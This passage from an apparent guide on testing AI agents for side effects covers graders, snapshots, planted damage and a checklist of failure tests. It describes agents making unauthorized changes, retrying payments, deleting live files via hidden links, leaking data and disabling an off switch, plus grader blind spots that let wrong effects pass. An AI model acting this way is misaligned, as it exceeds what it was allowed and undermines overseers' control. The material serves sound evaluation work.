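| *Δτ-Bench* | None for unrequested changes | Any extra change |
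| *Task Success Is Not Enough* | A list of authorized changes | Harm done by an authorized change |

These graders don't have to simulate the agent doing nothing, but that shortcut fails once other people work on the same data. In *SWE-Touch* (2026), users edit the code while a coding agent works on it, so a simple before-and-after comparison would attribute their edits to the agent. To tell the edits apart, the tester needs a record of who changed what, or a second copy of the code that receives only the users' edits.

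### Checking the checker

A comparison may report no damage because it cannot detect it. *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (2026) checks for this by planting known damage in every type of database before the experiment and requiring the comparison to find it. The comparison covers permissions and settings as well as data, and the agent's own account never counts as evidence. A recovery drill then separates lasting losses from those the database can repair.

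*Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* (2026) plants wrong effects in otherwise correct runs and checks whether existing graders still pass them. Its independent check for AppWorld counts the rows each run writes but doesn't compare their contents. In 33 runs that the grader passed, the count hadn't changed, so the experimenters couldn't tell whether the grader had missed something. A test like this needs to list the errors its independent check can't detect.

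A test that checks only an agent's final answer can miss repeated actions. If an agent sends a payment and the confirmation is lost, the agent may retry without checking whether the first payment went through, charge the customer twice, and still pass. *UndoBench* (2026) therefore separates the request, the change it makes on the remote service, and the result the user wanted.

Even the timing of the snapshot can affect the results. *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation* (2026) found that exporting the state after AppWorld's grader had run, instead of before, would have reduced the number of replays counted as faithful from 42 to 35 in one group and from 68 to 58 in another, because grading changed which database the export read from.

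A snapshot can also miss effects outside the area it covers. In a September 2026 cleanup reported by TechRadar, a coding agent followed hidden links out of a test copy, and 48,218 live files were lost. Comparing the test folder before and after would have shown roughly the deletions that the job required, because the live files were stored elsewhere. Making another copy of the folder for a trial run might not have helped, because a copied link can still point to the original files. A snapshot of the whole disk would have revealed the loss, but if those files had been running a shop, no snapshot could have recorded the effect on customers who found it closed.

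In *Task Success Is Not Enough*, about half of the runs with unauthorized changes affected someone outside the workspace, usually through a message. The benchmark can record that the message went out, but not what a real recipient would have done next. Leaks are even harder to measure, because reading a confidential record and repeating it elsewhere leaves the database unchanged. The tester has to log everything that leaves the copy and judge it separately.

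### A list of tests

Each test below needs several random seeds, a range of penalty weights and a hidden score that doesn't use the penalty's own baseline. The tester should also record task completion, since an agent that does nothing passes most of the tests.

| What to run | What failure looks like | What to revisit |
|---|---|---|
| The default policy by itself, in a world with chance events | The agent receives a penalty for doing nothing | The prediction, especially whether both futures share the same chance events |
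| No task reward, while a person uses something up | The agent stops the person | The baseline, if it is the starting state |
| A one-time reward for saving an object that would otherwise break | The agent saves it, then lets it break | The moment at which the futures part, or a reward that ends too early |
| A task that starts delayed damage which the agent could still prevent | The agent leaves the door open | The moment at which the futures part, if it is the last action |
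| A task in which stopping is dangerous, such as driving | The agent spills the coffee without a penalty | The default policy |
| A task with one unavoidable irreversible step and several avoidable ones | The agent takes the avoidable ones too | The deviation measure |
| An off switch that the agent can reach | The agent disables it, or presses it without being asked | Whether gains count, how far ahead the prediction looks, and the weight |
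| Weights from very high to very low | The agent goes from idle to harmful with nothing useful in between | The deviation measure first, then the step size of the search |
| Two agents, either of which could do the damage alone | Both do it, and neither receives a penalty | The attribution of shared effects |
| A person in danger whom the agent can save only by breaking something | The agent protects the object | The task reward, or a penalty that counts welcome changes |
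| Other people editing the same files | The agent erases their work, or receives a penalty for it | The baseline, and the record of who changed what |
| Known damage planted in a finished run | The comparison finds nothing | The features and the edges of the snapshot |
| A task with outgoing messages, payments or confidential data | The final state looks clean, but something has left the copy | The log of outgoing actions, and which of them need a person's approval |
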